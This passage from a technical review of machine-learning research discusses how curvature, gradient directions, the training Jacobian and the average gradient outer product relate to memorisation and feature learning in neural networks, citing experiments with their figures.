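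$$W=\sum_{i,j}\,(u_i^\top Wv_j)\;u_iv_j^\top$$

and delete the terms with the smallest eigenvalues.

The steepest directions of the average loss should correspond to mechanisms shared across examples. Earlier work had linked memorisation to *high* curvature, because the loss on a memorised example rises steeply when the weights change, but averaging over the data reverses this. Suppose a memorised example has curvature 100 along a direction in which the loss on every other example is flat. In a data set of 10,000 examples, the average curvature along that direction is only 0.01, while a shared mechanism with curvature 1 on every example has an average curvature of 1.

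Merullo and colleagues edited three layers of OLMo-2, a 7-billion-parameter language model, keeping only the terms that made up 60% of the total curvature. They compared this with deleting small singular values of $W$, which needs no gradients, and with BalancedSubnet, which trains on examples of the text to be forgotten. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text.

| Edit | Memorised training text recited | Memorised quotations recited | Perplexity |
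|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.0 |
| Low-curvature terms deleted | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.8 |
| Small singular values deleted | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.5 |
| BalancedSubnet | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.6 |

Curvature did no better than singular values here, which weakens the case that it provides special information. Its advantage was clearer in an image classifier trained with 10% random labels. The curvature and singular-value edits both cut the share of random labels that the network reproduced from 82% to 3.5%, but the curvature edit raised accuracy on new images from 67.0% to 71.7%, while the singular-value edit raised it only to 67.8%.

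The edit affected the language model's other abilities to different degrees. The model kept 95% to 106% of its original score on logical reasoning and 93% to 99% on questions with the source text supplied, but only 74% to 86% on factual recall and 66% to 74% on mathematics. On one word problem, the edited model wrote out the same correct reasoning as before but then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. So a network can depend on flat directions for some abilities. Merullo and colleagues can't tell whether arithmetic relies on memorised answers or on a precise mechanism that few inputs use.

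This is causal evidence about what a trained network uses, but not about how it learned. It also concerns a large part of the spectrum rather than a few outliers. It is compatible with Song and colleagues' finding that removing the leading directions from the updates doesn't stop training, because a network may need its weights to have the right values along a steep direction even if moving them further along it achieves nothing.

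### Gradient directions in modular arithmetic

In *Gradient-Direction Sensitivity Reveals Linear-Centroid Coupling Hidden by Optimizer Trajectories*, Xu (2026) measured directions while two-layer transformers learned addition, subtraction, multiplication and $a^2+b^2$ modulo 97. All of the networks generalised long after they had fitted the training data. Xu collected the gradients of the 131,072 attention weights at the last 20 checkpoints and took the top three singular vectors. For comparison, Xu did the same with the weight changes made by AdamW, a version of Adam that also shrinks the weights at every step.

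Xu used the *centroid* of each input as a stand-in for features. The centroid is the gradient of the correct answer's logit with respect to the embedded input. Xu nudged the attention weights along a direction, measured the average squared change in the centroids, and divided it by the median for 20 random directions. At their peak, the gradient directions scored roughly 100 to 330, depending on the task and the random seed. The directions of the weight changes scored only 3 to 9. Because the measure is squared, a score of 200 means the centroids moved about 14 times as far as they did for a typical random direction.

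These large scores are relative to a weak baseline, because most random directions barely change the outputs. Xu points out that the current gradient alone scores 648, and calls this nearly a tautology. The gradient and the centroids come from the same derivatives inside the network, so a push along the gradient must move the centroids a lot. A high score therefore shows that the network is sensitive to a direction, but not that the direction corresponds to a feature.

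Xu also ran a smaller test that comes closer to the G-matrix. At three points in one addition run, Xu took 512 per-example gradients, subtracted their mean and found the top three singular vectors, which are the leading eigenvectors of the gradient covariance $\Sigma$ for the attention weights. Their average score was 27 before training, 92 midway and 431 after the network had generalised. The score before training suggests that some of the coupling is plain sensitivity rather than something the network learned. The leading eigenvector was nearly perpendicular to the mean gradient at the start (cosine 0.07) and still far from aligned with it at the end (0.35), so it didn't indicate the direction of the next gradient step.

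In a network that learned all four tasks at once, the gradients of each separate task scored 20 to 45, while the weight-change directions scored below 1, worse than random ones. AdamW averages gradients over time, rescales each parameter and shrinks the weights, and each of these can hide, in the weight changes, the directions to which the centroids are most sensitive.

Xu then tested whether learning depends on the directions. On the addition task, Xu projected the gradient of the attention weights before passing it to AdamW and trained all other weights as usual.

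| Gradient of the attention weights | Steps until the network generalised (mean of three seeds) |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 3,358 |
| Only the three found directions | 1,525 |
| Only three random directions | 1,425 |
| Without the three found directions | 3,300 |
| Without three random directions | 3,358 |

Removing these directions did not delay or prevent learning. Training on only three of them made learning about 2.3 times faster, but training on random directions sped it up at least as much. The leading directions therefore show where the network is sensitive while features form, but they don't cause the features, which can form without movement along them. In an earlier version of the experiment, removing the directions from AdamW's update made learning 1.21 times faster. This effect disappeared when Xu projected them out of the gradient instead, and Xu attributes the speedup to information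 that leaks through the optimiser's running averages.

The speed-up doesn't show that learning fits into three fixed dimensions, because Xu drew a new random subspace at every step. Over a thousand steps, the weights could move in thousands of directions. AdamW's rescaling also takes each step partly out of the subspace. When Xu projected the update itself, the random subspaces gave a similar speed-up, but three random directions out of 131,072 retain only about 0.5% of a typical update's length, so the attention weights can hardly have moved in those runs. Perhaps this task needs little learning in the attention layers. A run with those weights frozen would have tested this.

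### Directions that training leaves alone

One can also look for directions in which training does not move the weights. In *Understanding Gradient Descent through the Training Jacobian*, Belrose and Scherlis (2024) computed the derivative of a network's final weights with respect to its initial weights. The singular values of this matrix measure how much training stretches or shrinks a small change in the initial weights. On a quadratic loss with Hessian $H$, continuous gradient descent for time $t$ gives the matrix $e^{-Ht}$, so a flat direction has a singular value of exactly 1 and training preserves any change along it.

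The main network had one hidden layer of 64 units and 4,810 parameters, and learned to classify small images of digits. About 3,000 of the singular values were extremely close to 1, around 500 were larger, and around 750 were clearly smaller. Belrose and Scherlis call the directions with singular values near 1 the bulk. Unlike the Hessian's bulk in the projection experiments, this bulk contains only directions that training leaves almost unchanged. About 1,800 active directions lie outside it.

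Experiments that restricted training to certain directions support this reading. Training within the bulk failed until the subspace had about 4,000 dimensions, by which point it included many active directions. Training on everything except the bulk worked as well as ordinary training, and about 300 of the directions with the smallest singular values were enough on their own. This last result is weaker evidence that those directions are special than it appears, because earlier work had trained similar classifiers in random subspaces of a few hundred to a few thousand dimensions.

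The bulk depends on the inputs but only weakly on the labels. Bulks from networks with different starting weights were much more similar to each other than random subspaces are, and the same was true of two runs that differed only in whether the labels were shuffled. When white noise replaced the digits, there was almost no bulk. Moving the trained weights along the bulk barely changed the predictions on test images, but it did change them on white noise and on images with inverted colours.

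This matrix can only be computed after a complete training run, but part of the bulk could be identified in advance. Belrose and Scherlis took the derivatives of the untrained network's log-probabilities with respect to its weights, and found about 600 directions with almost no effect on the predictions for digit images. These directions overlapped strongly with the bulk. The same derivatives determine much of G and the Gauss-Newton part, so one can partly predict from the inputs and the starting weights which directions the weights won't move in during training. Shuffling the labels hardly changes these directions, so knowing them doesn't help much in predicting which features the network will learn in the remaining ones.

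### The average gradient outer product

One more matrix often appears in claims that gradients reveal features, and it is easy to confuse with G. The *average gradient outer product* (AGOP) uses gradients of the network's output with respect to a layer's *inputs*, not gradients of the loss with respect to the parameters. For a layer with input $h$ and weights $W$, let $\delta$ be the derivative of a single output with respect to $Wh$. The two gradients are then

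$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial h}=W^\top\delta,\qquad \frac{\partial f}{\partial W}=\delta h^\top.$$

The average gradient outer product (AGOP) is built from the gradient of the network's output with respect to a layer's input, so it has only one row and one column per input dimension. G uses the gradient of the output with respect to the weights, multiplied by the residual.

In the Gaussian mixture with strong noise along an irrelevant direction $u$, the AGOP identifies features better than G or H does, because $W^\top\delta$ has no component along $u$ if the weights have none. But at zero weights the AGOP is zero in every direction, whereas G already contains the class means. The AGOP is therefore better suited to describing what a network has learned than to predicting what it will learn.

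The *neural feature ansatz* is the conjecture that after training, $W^\top W$ is proportional to some power of the AGOP. Beaglehole, Mitliagkas and Agarwala (2024), in *Feature learning as alignment*, tested it on a target that depends on only the first five coordinates of its input. After training, the cosine similarity between $W^\top W$ and the AGOP was 0.93, and both were concentrated on those five coordinates. Some similarity is automatic, because the AGOP equals $W^\top$ times a middle matrix, the average of $\delta\delta^\top$, times $W$. Replacing the middle matrix's eigenvectors with random ones, while keeping its eigenvalues, still gave a similarity of 0.53. The paper found that the rest comes from training, as changes in the weights line up with the middle matrix early on and then outgrow the starting weights, which brings the whole weight matrix into alignment.

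Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues, in *FACT*, replaced the conjecture with an identity. Multiplying the stationarity condition for a weight penalty, $W=-\nabla_WL/\beta$, by $W^\top$ gives

$$W^\top W=-\frac1{n\beta}\sum_i(\nabla_h\ell_i)\,h_i^\top.$$

In the first layer of networks trained on all of MNIST, the right-hand side of the identity had a correlation of 0.999 with $W^\top W$, compared with 0.909 for the square root of the AGOP. On CIFAR-10 with the same weight penalty, the correlations were 0.896 and 0.722. But the identity holds only once training has converged. The correlation was low for most of training and then rose sharply, so the identity doesn't predict features in advance.

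Both matrices can still help a predictor learn features. Boix-Adsera and colleagues fitted a kernel method, computed one of the matrices from the fitted model, used it to reweight the inputs, and fitted the method again. Across 120 tabular data sets, average accuracy rose from 83.7% without reweighting to 85.1% with the AGOP and 85.2% with their own formula. The same procedure, which uses no neural network, also learned modular addition and showed delayed generalisation. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because using the matrix to change the kernel improved the predictions.

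They also constructed a case where the ansatz fails. The target is $0.02\,x_1x_2+x_3x_4$, and nearly every input is $(1,1,0,0)$. The AGOP averages over the inputs, so it is concentrated on $x_1$ and $x_2$. The network must still fit the rare inputs, so it learns the much larger coefficient on $x_3x_4$ and puts most of its weight on $x_3$ and $x_4$. The similarity between $W^\top W$ and the AGOP was below 0.07, while the identity gave 0.994.
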